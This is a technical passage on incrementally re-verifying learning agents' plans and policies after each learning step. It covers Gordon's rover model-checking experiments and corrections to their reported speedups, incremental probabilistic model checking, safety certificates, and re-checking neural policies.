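The rover example shows how the re-check could let an unsafe plan through. First, the lander learns to stay in RECEIVING after a step in which the far rover delivered and both the intermediary rover and the lander received. This is safe for the response rule because the lander keeps receiving. The re-check starts from joint states where the lander is in RECEIVING. None of them leads back to the initial state (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), so that state loses its mark.

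Next, the intermediary rover learns to switch to DELIVERING after it has received while the far rover collected and the lander paused. From that initial state, the team can now go to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, PAUSING). If both rovers then deliver while the lander pauses, the team returns to the initial state. The team can repeat these two steps forever, with the far rover delivering every second step and the lander never receiving. The initial state has no mark, so the re-check doesn't start there and passes the edit.

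The remedy is to keep two sets of marks. The permanent set records every state the team might reach, and the checker uses it to choose starting points. The checker uses a temporary set during each search for loops and adds it to the permanent set only if the edit passes.

### Undoing or repairing a failed edit

If the agent returns to its old plan after a failed re-check, it has to restore the edited entry and the patched part of the product table, and remove the marks that the failed search added.

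Those marks differ from the stale marks that deletions leave, because no successful check ever covered the marked states. In the traced example, the search marked (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING) and found a fault there. Suppose the lander undoes its edit but the mark remains. Later, the intermediary rover learns to switch to DELIVERING after it has received while the far rover delivered and the lander received. This edit leads from (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, RECEIVING) to the faulty state. The search follows the edited action, meets the old mark and stops, so it passes a plan that can break the first rule. To prevent this, the checker can list the states it marks during each check and unmark them if the check fails.

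Repairing the edited plan instead requires a check that raises no false alarms and, Gordon adds, finds every real fault. In the table below, N is the number of joint states, A the number of joint actions, m the number of states in the automaton that represents violations, and B the number of bad states in its product with the plan. In the last two rows, y and z are the numbers of old and added actions on the edge, p the number of forbidden actions or triggers, and q the number of responses.

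| Re-check | Complete? | Worst-case cost grows with | Can it guide a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted search, invariance | Yes, if the marks are accurate | N × A | Yes |
| Restarted search, response | No, if it tracks only the first trigger | (B + 1) × N × m × A | Only if false alarms can be ruled out |
| Widening test, invariance | Yes, if the marks are accurate | z × p | Yes, if changed to list every fault instead of stopping at the first |
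| Widening test, response | No | y × q + z × (p + q) | No |

A repair can also break a different rule. The counterexample for the lander's edit begins with the intermediary rover switching to DELIVERING, so an obvious repair is to keep that rover in RECEIVING after the same joint action, which prevents the forbidden delivery. But the team can then stay in (DELIVERING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) forever, with the far rover delivering and the lander transmitting at every step. In that case the lander never receives, which breaks the second rule.

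The checker has to go back to the marks from the last plan that passed and check the edit and the repair as one small batch. It can't treat the repair as an ordinary learning step, because the plan just before the repair violates a property.

### What other incremental checkers store

Gordon's method handles deletions with little computation by letting its stored information go out of date. Sokolsky and Smolka's checker instead updates its stored results after both additions and deletions. It takes properties written as sets of equations in a logic called the modal mu-calculus. For each system state and each variable in the equations, it stores whether the variable is true in that state. Each stored value also has a counter, which records how many of the values it depends on are currently true, or in some cases false. When a transition appears or disappears, the checker adjusts the counters,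 changes any values that no longer fit, and passes the effects on to the values that depend on them.

Loops make it difficult to re-check a plan starting from its old values. In a system where state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads nowhere, the property "the system can continue forever" is false in both states. Adding a transition from state 2 back to state 1 makes the property true in both. But each state's value now depends only on the other's, so the old "false" values are still consistent with each other, and a checker that continued from them would never correct them.

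Sokolsky and Smolka solve this by guessing. When a change might have created such a loop, the checker provisionally sets a value on it to "true", follows the consequences, then compares the guess with the counters and reverses it if they disagree. For properties where "false" is the right default, it guesses "false" instead. In their best case, the re-check time depends only on the number of changes. Re-checking a scheduler after one deletion took about 0.01 seconds whether it had two processes or ten. In a bad case, a wrong guess spread along a whole chain of states and had to be undone, and the re-check took about 75% longer than the original check.

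This checker can also handle properties about available options, such as whether the system can reach a deadlock. It re-checks them after a deletion, which would help with a rule like "the rover can always return home", because Gordon's guarantee for deletions doesn't cover such rules.

A program can have far too many states to list, so software checkers build a simplified model that tracks only certain facts, such as whether a lock is held. If the model produces a false counterexample, the checker adds facts that rule it out and tries again. In *Lazy Abstraction*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues introduced a method that builds and refines a single model as needed, with more detail in some parts than in others. *Extreme Model Checking* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) extended this method to reuse partial results from earlier checks while a program is under development. The name comes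 from extreme programming, in which developers test the software again after each small change.

*Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification* (Beyer, Löwe and colleagues, 2013) describes extreme model checking as one of several methods that reuse a stored graph of the program's states. Such methods have to confirm that the parts affected by a change are still valid. Beyer and colleagues instead keep only the "precision", the list of facts the checker needed to track, and use it to build a new model of the changed program. An outdated precision can't make the result unsound. At worst, the checker tracks useless facts or has to find missing ones. As *Reuse of Verification Results* notes, precisions are also compact and need no separate validity check.

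In one example, a Linux device driver, proving that the code used spinlocks correctly took 24 rounds of refinement. With the stored precision, the next revision needed none. Across 1,119 revisions of 62 drivers, one of the two types of analysis ran more than four times as fast on average with reuse. Somorjai's *Regression Verification with Precision Reuse* reports on a later replication in which reuse still usually helped, but by less, because newer checkers spend a smaller share of their time on refinement.

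Other methods store summaries of what each procedure and loop does. *Efficient Summary Reuse for Software Regression Verification* reports that this saved 84% to 93% of the analysis time on 3,675 revisions of Linux drivers. Some methods instead try to prove the new version equivalent to the old one, and *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) surveys several of them. These suit code cleanups that aren't meant to change what a program does, but are less useful for a learning agent, whose behaviour is supposed to change.

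*Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes a system that optimizes AI infrastructure and stores proofs at two levels. It keeps certificates for the parts of a program that haven't changed. It also keeps individual results from a logic solver, which it reuses only if the formula, the specification, the checker and the solver's settings all match. Before reusing anything, it recomputes what has to be proved about the changed program, and it never counts an unresolved result as a proof. In a controlled series of 16 revisions, three of which contained deliberate faults, reusing certificates gave the same verdict as full checking in all 192 comparisons.

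## How to read the reported speedups

In Gordon's experiments, one incremental check was about half a billion times as fast as full reverification, while another was only about 1.2 times as fast on the same plans and edits. The larger speedup is due more to a very slow full check than to a clever incremental one. Two wrong totals also distort some of the speedups in between.

### The experiments

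Each run used three agents with random plans of 25 or 45 states each, and 12 joint actions. The experiments tested five invariance and five response properties. Gordon ran every algorithm six times per property, so each reported time is a mean over 30 runs. Each run had new plans and one random edit, and all the algorithms compared used the same plans and edits.

The experiments covered two kinds of edit. A general edit changed one entry in one agent's own plan, and a widening added one joint action to an edge of a joint plan.

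The "spd" column in Gordon's tables gives incremental time divided by full time, which is the inverse of a speedup. An entry of 0.00435 means that the full check took 230 times as long as the incremental one. The table below gives speedups instead, with two corrections to the invariance figures for general edits.

| Edit and property | Incremental method | Full check, 45 states | Incremental check, 45 states | Speedup, 45 states | Speedup, 25 states |
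|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, invariance | Restarted search | 0.405 s | 0.00115 s | 353 (230 as printed) | 151 (909 as printed) |
| General, response | Restarted search | 0.771 s | 0.093 s | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| Widening, invariance | Restarted search | 0.205 s | 3 μs | about 70,000 | about 12,000 |
| Widening, invariance | Quick test | 0.205 s | 2 μs | about 100,000 | about 24,000 |
| Widening, response | Restarted search | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | 1.2 | 1.02 |
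| Widening, response | Quick test | 2,871 s | 6 μs | about 480 million | about 14 million |

### Two wrong totals

For general edits, each total should be the time spent building the product table plus the time spent searching it. At 25 states, the full invariance check took 0.031594 seconds to build the table and 0.024877 seconds to search it. These add up to 0.056471 seconds, but the printed total is 0.340817. That total would be correct if building had taken 0.31594 seconds, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. The smaller building time must be right, because the 45-state table has almost six times as many entries and took only 0.193 seconds to build.

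The other error is in the total time for the incremental check at 45 states. Patching the table took 0.000617 seconds and searching took 0.000528 seconds, so the total should be 0.001145 seconds. The printed total of 0.001762 seconds counts the patch twice.

The corrections reverse the trend in the speedup for invariance properties. As printed, the speedup falls from 909 to 230 as the plans grow, which would be a bad sign for larger systems. With the correct totals, it rises from 151 to 353. The algorithm should also produce a rise, because the patch recomputes one table entry in 300 when the agents have 25 states each, and one in 540 when they have 45. Gordon's main finding, that incremental checks are faster, holds either way. But two plan sizes are weak evidence for any trend. Gordon left out dense 65-state plans because timing them accurately would have occupied a processor for too long.

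### Where the time went

The full invariance check at 45 states spent about half its time building the product table and half searching it. Patching the table but still searching all of it would only have doubled the speed. The rest of the gain came from restarting the search at the edit. The restarted search took about half a millisecond, so it can hardly have gone beyond the edited transitions before it reached states the earlier check had marked.

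The speedup also depends heavily on the size of the edit. Changing a table entry for one of three agents can affect 2,025 joint states, while a widening in a joint plan affects only one. With the same restarted search, the speedup was 353 in the first case and about 70,000 in the second, although part of that difference arises because the joint plan needs no product table for an invariance check. Rounding to the nearest microsecond also makes the second figure imprecise, because a reading of 3 microseconds could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5. That puts the speedup between about 59,000 and 82,000.

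Response properties gained much less. At 45 states, patching cut the time spent on the product table from 0.587 seconds to under 0.002, but restarting the search only halved the search time, from 0.183 seconds to 0.091. For these properties, the restarted search covers everything downstream of the edit, which can be most of the plan when the plan is random and has many transitions. The search speedup also fell from 2.7 times at 25 states to 2.0 at 45, which contributed to the drop in the overall speedup from 12.7 to 8.3. The speedup might be larger for a plan with distinct phases that the agents never return to, since an edit in a late phase would have little downstream of it.

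The baseline was also slower than it had to be. Schwoon and Esparza's *A Note on On-The-Fly Verification Algorithms* explains that model checkers of this type usually build the product while they search, so they never compute the parts they don't reach. Gordon's program built the whole table first, which took about three quarters of the full response check's time. The response table took three times as long to build as the invariance table, because it includes the automaton that represents violations, yet searching it took slightly less time than searching the invariance table. This suggests that the search reached only about a third of the response table. A checker that built only that third might have finished in half the time, which would reduce the speedup from about 8 to about 4.

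None of the general edits in these runs broke a property. Gordon attributes this to the particular random plans, but the design may have made it inevitable. To make the properties hold at the start, Gordon left the table entries for forbidden actions and triggers blank. If all three agents' tables had these blanks, an edit to one table couldn't let the team take a forbidden action or a trigger, because the other two agents would still block it. The speedups of 353 and 8.3 therefore come from edits that passed, and don't show how the method performs when it finds a fault.

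### The half-billion figure

The runs with widened conditions did contain faults. The half-billion-fold speedup is for a quick test that took 6 microseconds, compared with a full response check that averaged 2,871 seconds (48 minutes). After the general edits, the full response check took 0.77 seconds on plans of the same size.

The program was so slow because it listed every error, an average of 12,553 per run. Each error was a bad state on a reachable loop, and every bad state set off its own nested search. Search time averaged 0.23 seconds per error, more than the 0.18 seconds a whole search took after a general edit, so in effect the program searched the plan again for each error.

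The program didn't have to repeat work across nested searches. Gordon adapted it from an algorithm by Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues, in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, which combines all the nested searches into one. The algorithm waits until the main search has finished with everything reachable from a bad state before looking for a loop there. In this order, the marks from one nested search remain valid for the next, so together the nested searches visit each state at most once. The algorithm also stops at the first bad loop.

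Gordon's version starts a nested search as soon as the main search reaches a bad state. This can find the first error sooner, but the program then has to erase its marks before every nested search. Suppose one bad state leads to a second, and only the second lies on a loop. The nested search from the first state passes through the loop and marks it. If the marks stayed, the search from the second state would skip the loop and miss the error. The timed runs didn't stop at the first error, so they included the extra searching without benefiting from finding that error sooner.

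Even a complete list of errors doesn't require thousands of searches. A strongly connected component is a group of states that can all reach one another, made as large as possible. A bad state lies on a loop exactly when its component contains at least one transition. Schwoon and Esparza describe an algorithm by Robert Tarjan that finds all the components in time proportional to the size of the plan. Courcoubetis and colleagues had already called this the usual approach in 1991, but avoided it to save memory.

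Building the table took about 0.7 seconds in these runs, and one or two passes over it would have added perhaps another second. A good full check would therefore have taken one or two seconds on the same machine, making the quick test roughly 170,000 to 330,000 times as fast. That speedup is still very large, but it is less than a thousandth of the published one.

The slow baseline also makes the 1.2 figure hard to interpret. The restarted search found the same errors as the full check and ran the same kind of nested search for each, so it could save little time. Using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, Gordon found no statistically significant difference between the two at the 1% level. This test treats the two sets of runs as independent, but both algorithms worked on the same plans, so a paired test might have detected a small difference. Neither result shows how a restarted search would compare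 with an efficient full check on faulty plans.

### What the quick test leaves undone

The two methods in the half-billion comparison also do different jobs. The full check finds every error and can guide a repair, while the quick test only accepts or rejects an edit. At 45 states, the quick test rejected 22 of 30 edits (73%). Only 7 of those edits broke the property, and the other 15 rejections were false alarms. The test therefore accepted only 8 of the 23 safe edits.

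These counts also imply that the full checks varied widely around their 48-minute average. Only the 7 faulty plans can have produced errors, about 54,000 each on average. If those plans also took nearly all the time, as the time per error suggests, they averaged more than three hours each, while many of the other full checks may have finished in about a second.

Gordon argues that the test's speed makes up for its false alarms, because an agent could try many edits until one passes, in much less time than one full check takes. This is a good argument for an evolutionary learner, which generates random variations and can discard most of them. At the observed acceptance rate, it would need about four attempts per accepted edit, or about 22 microseconds of testing. The argument is much weaker for a rover with a broken wheel, which may need one particular change. If the test rejects that change,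 the rover has to run a slower check or go without the change.

### How a fallback limits the speedup

Suppose an agent runs a fast test after every learning step and falls back on the full check whenever the test rejects. Let t be the time for the fast test, T the time for the full check, and r the fraction of steps that need the fallback. The average time per step is t + rT, so

speedup = T / (t + rT) = 1 / (r + t/T) < 1/r.

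If all full checks take the same time, the speedup can't exceed 1/r, where r is the rejection rate, however fast the test is. With Gordon's rejection rate of 73%, the limit is about 1.4. Making the test a thousand times faster would barely change the speedup, while halving the rejection rate would double the limit.

If some full checks take longer than others, the gain can be even smaller. A sound test rejects every faulty edit, and in Gordon's program the faulty edits had the slowest full checks. The fallback would still have run all of those checks, so the agent would have skipped only the full checks on the 8 accepted edits. If those took about a second each, the agent would have saved about 8 seconds out of the nearly 24 hours that the 30 runs took.

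If the fallback is s times as fast as the full check, the limit rises to s/r. At the same rejection rate, using a restarted search as the fallback would give a limit of about 11 if its speedup were 8.3, but only about 1.6 with the speedup of 1.2 measured on the faulty plans.

The same formula covers learning steps that need no check at all. If nine steps in ten are deletions, which can't break either kind of property, and the tenth needs a full check, the speedup is at most 10. To get a hundredfold speedup, the agent would have to avoid the full check on at least 99 steps out of 100. Gordon's timings can't show what speedup a working agent would get, because they cover only edits that need a check, not the mix of edits an agent would make.

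### The first proof and the memory it needs

The incremental timings also leave out the first full check, which produces the table and the marks that later checks reuse. If the first check takes as long as any other full check, and k learning steps follow with a speedup of s each, the speedup over the whole period is

(k + 1) / (1 + k/s).

When the first check is included, the overall speedup after k learning steps can't exceed k + 1. After ten steps, a speedup of 353 per step gives 10.7 overall, and a speedup of 8.3 per step gives 5. Leaving out the first check makes sense if engineers run it before deployment, when they have plenty of time, but not if the agent often has to replace its whole plan and start a new proof.

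An incremental checker that patches a stored product table also needs memory to hold the whole table. At four bytes per entry, the table for three 45-state agents takes up about 4.4 megabytes, and a fourth agent would raise that to almost 200 megabytes. Courcoubetis and colleagues point out that a checker that builds the product during the search doesn't need to store the whole graph.

### Checking a speedup claim

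- Baseline: find out whether the full check is the best one available. For loops in a finite-state plan, its running time should grow in proportion to the size of the product, without an extra search for every bad state. A gain measured against an old checker may also shrink with a newer one, as happened when Somorjai repeated the tests of precision reuse.
- Failures: look at how many learning steps broke the property, and whether both checks stopped at the first fault. If the incremental check can raise false alarms, add the cost of the fallback or count the useful learning steps that the agent lost.
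- First proof and storage: see whether the timings include the first full check and any work needed to save, load or update its results. Compare the memory needed as well.
- Size of change: a result for one table entry may not carry over to a batch of edits. Even a single entry can affect one joint state or thousands, depending on whether the agents share a plan.
- Mean or best case: ask for the median and the slowest run along with the mean, since a few very slow checks can dominate an average. An agent that has to wait for each result also needs to know how long the wait could be, which no speedup figure can tell it.

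## Re-checking a policy in a model with probabilities

Gordon's plans leave out chance, but a real rover can slip on a slope, so the same action in the same state can have different results. Almost any policy then carries some risk of a crash, and the property sets a limit on that risk, such as "the probability of ever crashing is at most 5%". A learning step can push the risk above that limit without making any new state reachable, so marks on visited states are no longer enough and the checker has to store numbers.

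### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process is a model with a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π picks one action π(s) in each state. Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and leaves a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

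Let p(s) be the probability that the agent, starting from s, ever reaches an unsafe state. If s is unsafe, p(s) = 1. For every other state,

p(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · p(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk in a state is therefore the average of the risks in the states that may follow, weighted by how likely each one is.

These equations can have more than one solution. If an action always leaves the rover where it is, the equation for that state is p(s) = p(s), which any number satisfies. The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. The most common way to approximate them is value iteration, which starts with 1 in the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equations repeatedly until the numbers barely change.

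Gordon's result about deletions has a counterpart here. A checker can also compute the highest crash probability that any policy could cause. If that probability is within the limit, the agent can switch to any other policy in the model without a re-check. But most interesting models contain some policy that exceeds the limit, such as one that drives the rover off a cliff, so the proof usually has to be about the policy the agent follows.

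### Which probabilities can change

Suppose learning changes the action in one state, c. Runs that never visit c are as likely as before, so p(s) can change only if the agent can reach c from s. The agent can reach c from the same states in the old and new chains, because the steps before its first visit to c don't depend on the action taken there. If learning changes the actions in several states, p(s) can change only if the agent can reach at least one of them from s.

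Gordon's search runs forwards from an edit to find newly reachable states, but changes in probability spread backwards. If the rover learns a riskier way down the last slope before home, the risk goes up everywhere that leads to that slope and stays the same at home.

The checker can divide the model into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. There are no loops between components, so it can solve them one at a time, starting with those that lead to no others. After a change, it keeps the values of every component that can't reach the changed state. It recomputes the component containing that state, then works backwards through the components that lead into it. If a recomputed component's values don't change, the checker stops following that route.

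In *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu (2011) built this method into PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. They shifted some of the probabilities in three randomly chosen states and timed the re-check. In a follow-up, *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues repeated the tests with a faster implementation and added a model based on the flight software of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. The table gives some of the times from the follow-up.

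| Model | States | Standard full check | Full check by components | Incremental check | Speedup over the component check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing network addresses | 2,288,771 | 575 s | 14.1 s | 1.9 s | 7.4 |
| Reaching consensus, 2 processes | 32,486 | 63 s | 2.3 s | 1.4 s | 1.6 |
| Reaching consensus, 3 processes | 2,259,817 | 478 s | 9.4 s | 0.4 s | 24 |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 59 s | 8.1 s | 1.7 s | 4.8 |
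| Mars rover software | 2,955,064 | 97 s | 14.9 s | 2.6 s | 5.7 |

The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for Gordon's timings. On the address model, the incremental check was about 300 times as fast as the standard check, but most of that gain came from working by components and in parallel, which a full check can also do. The reported average speedup over the best full check is more than ten. The printed times give an average closer to nine, though rounding in the shortest ones could explain the gap.

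Speedups also vary a lot within one model family. In the 2011 tests, re-checking a two-process consensus model with 24,678 states took 0.03 seconds, while a full check took 5.3. For a slightly larger version with 32,486 states, the re-check took 11.2 seconds and the full check 11.1. The difference is probably due to where the three random states fell, since a change near the end of the protocol affects nearly everything before it.

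The method can optionally save more time by ignoring small changes. If the values next to a component have changed by less than a tolerance ε, the checker keeps the component's old values, and the resulting error is also below ε. That bound holds for only one re-check, so up to a thousand such errors could add up over a thousand learning steps, unless the checker measures each change against the values it used when it last recomputed the component.

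### When the transitions themselves change

Both sets of experiments assume that no transition appears or disappears. Switching to a different action often breaks this assumption, because the new action can lead to states that the old one couldn't. The argument about which values can change still holds, but the components of the chain may merge or split.

One remedy is to find the components again after each learning step, which takes time proportional to the size of the chain. Another is to compute them once for the whole decision process, counting the transitions of every available action. The order of these components stays valid for every policy, since fixing a policy only removes transitions, but the components are larger. If the rover can get from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else under some policy, nearly the whole model is one component and the checker can reuse little.

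Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2012), in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, allowed structural changes and got smaller gains. Their program rebuilds only the affected part of the model, which was up to about 12 times as fast as rebuilding all of it on the rover software. To find the worst case over all policies, it starts from the worst policy of the previous run. This cut the time on one address model with up to 5.8 million states from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds, but in a few cases it was slightly slower than starting afresh.

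### Solving once for a formula

If learning only ever adjusts a few probabilities, the checker can leave them as symbols and solve for a formula. Daws introduced this approach, known as parametric model checking, for Markov chains in 2004. The usual algorithm removes states one by one. To remove state e, it takes each pair of states i and j such that i leads to e and e leads to j, and adds

P(i, e) · P(e, j) / (1 − P(e, e))

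to the probability of going directly from i to j. The denominator accounts for the times the agent stays in e before leaving. When only the start and the target remain, the probability between them is the answer.

Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018), in *Incremental Verification of Parametric and Reconfigurable Markov Chains*, use the address protocol as an example. A device picks a random address, which is already taken with probability q. It then sends n queries, each of which fails to reveal the clash with probability p, and picks again if it discovers one. The probability of ending up with an address that is already taken is

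q·pⁿ / (1 − q(1 − pⁿ)).

With q = 0.2, p = 0.1 and n = 3, this is about 0.025%. If the network gets worse and p rises to 0.2, we substitute the new value and get 0.2%, without any model checking.

This suits a policy that chooses its actions at random, if learning changes only the probabilities of those actions. It's less suitable for a policy that switches actions outright. According to Forejt and colleagues, the formulas can grow exponentially for a decision process whose choices are still open, and the method they considered doesn't handle changes in structure.

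Gainer and colleagues partly avoid the structural problem by choosing the order in which they remove states. They first remove the states that will never change, store the result, and leave the volatile states, which may change, until last. After a change, only the last few removals need repeating. For the address protocol, the computation needed to go from n to n + 1 queries stayed constant, while the computation needed to start again grew with n. An engineer could do the same for a rover that may learn new behaviour in only 20 places, by treating those places and the states their actions lead to as volatile. The gains were smaller on a model of synchronising clocks, where most states have many neighbours and a change spreads widely.

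### Storing upper bounds

Value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below, so stopping too early underestimates the probability of a crash and makes a policy look safer than it is. Until about a decade ago, the popular model checkers had no sound rule for when to stop, and they could stop while still far from the true result, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*.

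A proof of safety needs only an upper bound. Suppose the checker stores a number v(s) between 0 and 1 for every state, such that

- v(s) = 1 in every unsafe state
- v(s) ≥ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · v(s′) in every other state.

The second condition requires that the expected value of v after the next step is no higher than its current value. Any v that meets both conditions is an upper bound on the risk, so p(s) ≤ v(s) for every s.

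To prove this, let pₙ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. For n = 0, it is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so p₀(s) ≤ v(s). Now assume that pₙ ≤ v in every state. In a state that isn't unsafe,

pₙ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · pₙ(s′) ≤ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · v(s′) ≤ v(s).

The bound therefore holds for every n. As n grows, pₙ(s) rises towards p(s), so p(s) can't exceed v(s) either. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. Their version also covers bounds over all policies, and they verified it with a proof assistant. They call such a vector a certificate because a simple program can check it, so users don't have to trust the model checker that produced it.

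The condition for state s depends on the policy only through the action taken in s. If the new policy takes the same action there as the old one, the inequality is unchanged and still holds. So after a learning step, the checker has to test the inequality only in the states where the action changed. If it holds in all of them, v is a valid certificate for the new policy, and the risk from the initial state is still at most the value of v at that state.

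This re-check takes the least work of any in this setting. The amount of work depends on the number of changed states and how many next states each of their actions has. The re-check doesn't use components, and changes can add or remove transitions. A batch of changes passes if each change passes alone. The vector never changes, so errors can't build up over many learning steps, and there is nothing to restore after a rejection.

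A learner can do the test in advance by listing, for each state, the actions that satisfy the inequality. Any policy that uses only the actions listed for each state is safe, however often it changes.

### A five-state example

Suppose a rover has to get from START to HOME, by a ridge or a valley, with at most a 5% chance of crashing. Its policy and exact risks are as follows.

| State | What the policy's action leads to | Risk |
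|---|---|---|
| START | RIDGE 50%, VALLEY 50% | 0.03 |
| RIDGE | back to START 50%, HOME 47.5%, CRASH 2.5% | 0.04 |
| VALLEY | HOME 98%, CRASH 2% | 0.02 |
| HOME | stays there | 0 |
| CRASH | stays there | 1 |

The checker stores these risks as v. They satisfy the inequality with equality. For RIDGE, for instance, 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.025 = 0.04.

The rover now learns to leave the ridge by a path that always leads to VALLEY. The expected v is 0.02, which is below the stored 0.04, so the change passes after one comparison. The change adds a transition, removes three and breaks the loop between START and RIDGE, none of which matters for the test. The true risk from START falls to 2%, although the certificate still guarantees only that it is at most 3%.

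Suppose the rover instead changes the original policy by learning a faster route through the valley, on which it crashes 4% of the time. The expected v is now 0.04, above the stored 0.02, so the test rejects the change. This is a false alarm, because solving the equations again gives a risk of 0.0433 from START, which is still under 5%.

This happened because the vector held the exact risks, which left no slack. The test therefore rejected any action even slightly riskier than the old one. The limit allowed a 5% risk at START, and the original policy's risk there was only 3%. If the checker instead stores 0.05 for START, RIDGE and VALLEY, the original policy still satisfies every inequality, and both changes pass, separately or together. The test then rejects a valley route only if it crashes more than 5% of the time, and such a route would break the limit if the rest of the original policy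 stayed the same.

Slack is limited, and giving more to one state can leave less for others, so it helps to know where the agent is likely to learn. When the test rejects a change, the checker can recompute the affected states and, if the policy turns out to be safe, use the result as a new vector. Frequent rejections would limit the speedup, as they did for Gordon's quick test.

### Rounding, and promises to arrive

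Another drawback of an exact vector is that when both sides of an inequality are equal, a rounding error in the last digit can break it. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary floating-point computation produced many invalid certificates. They got far more valid ones by rounding in the safe direction and slowing the iteration down a little, and they check every certificate with exact fractions. Their two best methods together certified 396 of 447 test cases. Producing a certificate usually took under a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out above ten million. Their verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for up to a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the file. These times are for all states, so they apply to the first proof.

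The upper-bound test also passes a rover that learns to stay at START forever, because the expected value of v after each step equals its current value. This rover never crashes, but it never reaches HOME either. A requirement such as "reach HOME with probability at least 90%" needs a lower bound. Reversing the inequality isn't enough to establish one, because the motionless rover satisfies the reversed inequality too.

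For lower bounds, the certificate also gives each state a rank, which is 0 at the target. Every state with a positive lower bound must have a finite rank and at least one possible next state with a lower rank. This condition guarantees some chance of progress, and the motionless rover fails to meet it. Like the inequality, the rank condition concerns only the action taken in that state, so the checker needs to look only at changed states.

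### Comparing two neural policies state by state

In a finite model, the checker can build a table of a neural policy's actions by running the network on each state. After a training step, it runs the new network, compares the chosen actions with the stored table, and tests the inequality wherever they differ. Even if every weight has changed, the agent's behaviour is the same if the network chooses the same actions in every state that the agent can reach. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) calls two policies with identical induced chains "observationally indistinguishable".

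The first proof may cover only the states that the old policy could reach. The checker can then set v to 1 in all other states, which is always valid because no expected value of v can exceed 1. If a changed action leads to one of these states, the checker counts that as a possible crash.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) shows why such a comparison has to cover the effects of the changed actions as well as their number. In Gross's experiments, a large language model writes the weights of a small network directly as numbers and then edits them. The tool COOL-MC builds the Markov chain by querying the network in every reachable state, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that the policy meets its requirement.

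In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until both were done, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. An edit raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Presumably, the edit mostly improved actions in states that the taxi never visited and also made the policy worse somewhere on its actual route. Another round of edits, guided by the model checker, restored the probability to 1.

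Gross runs the full check each time, which is easy for models with at most 16,496 states. A stored certificate could replace some of those checks, but it would also need ranks because the taxi has to finish its jobs. The comparison should also use the action the taxi actually takes, because two different network outputs can lead to the same move. When the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order.

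Finding the states where the action changed takes longer than testing them. One gradient update may change the action in a handful of states or in thousands, and the checker has to run the new network on all the states in question to find out which. Gross's taxi network needs about 1,500 multiplications per state, or about 25 million for the largest model, which is very little computation. A network with ten million weights would need around 100 trillion multiplications for a model with ten million states.

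A full check has to query the network as well. If Q is the time for those queries and E the time to build and solve the equations, and both checks query the same states, then the speedup is at most

(Q + E) / Q = 1 + E/Q.

The saving can be large for a small network in a complicated model, where E is much larger than Q, but for a large network in a simple model the speedup is close to 1 however few actions have changed. A policy that takes camera images or other continuous inputs has no list of states to go through, so verifying it requires proofs about whole regions of inputs.

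*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides methods for checking trained policies into those that examine one decision at a time and those that follow the consequences over many steps. One-step methods are more mature and scale better, but can miss dangers that develop slowly. A stored certificate has some of the benefits of both. Computing v involves the computationally intensive analysis over many steps, and each later re-check is a one-step test.

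### When the model changes too

All these checks are valid only if the model's probabilities are right. Those probabilities can change even when the agent learns nothing. For example, as a rover's wheels wear down, an action that slipped 2% of the time may start to slip 6% of the time. If engineers know the new probabilities, they can treat the change like a learning step and test the inequality wherever the probabilities changed.

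*VeRecycle* (2025) applies this idea to systems with continuous states, neural policies and neural certificates for reaching a goal while avoiding danger. By ignoring the states that a change didn't affect, it ran about a hundred times as fast as one baseline. Computing a new certificate from scratch was the slowest option. When the old certificate was loose, a slower method that refined it could prove a stronger guarantee.

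Another option is to prepare for the change. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) describes how to compute one certificate that takes both the state and the model's parameters as inputs. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, as with v. If such a certificate covers every slip rate from 1% to 10%, then after a change from 2% to 6% we only need to check the bound it gives for 6%, without a new proof.

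Often nobody knows the new probabilities. For this case, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proposes watching the deployed system and testing statistically whether the certificate's condition still holds. The monitor reads a single stream of states and raises an alarm once it has enough evidence that the condition fails. Until then, the rover may be relying on a certificate that is no longer valid, and it can take a long time to get any evidence about a rarely visited state.

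## Re-using the old proof search for an updated neural policy

Verifying a neural policy that reads a camera image or a slope angle requires proving that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a region. This often takes a long search through separate cases. A training step invalidates the old proof, but reusing the old search's division into cases can make the next proof faster.

These are usually one-step proofs of properties such as "whatever the slope, motor power never exceeds 1.5".

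### Bounding the output

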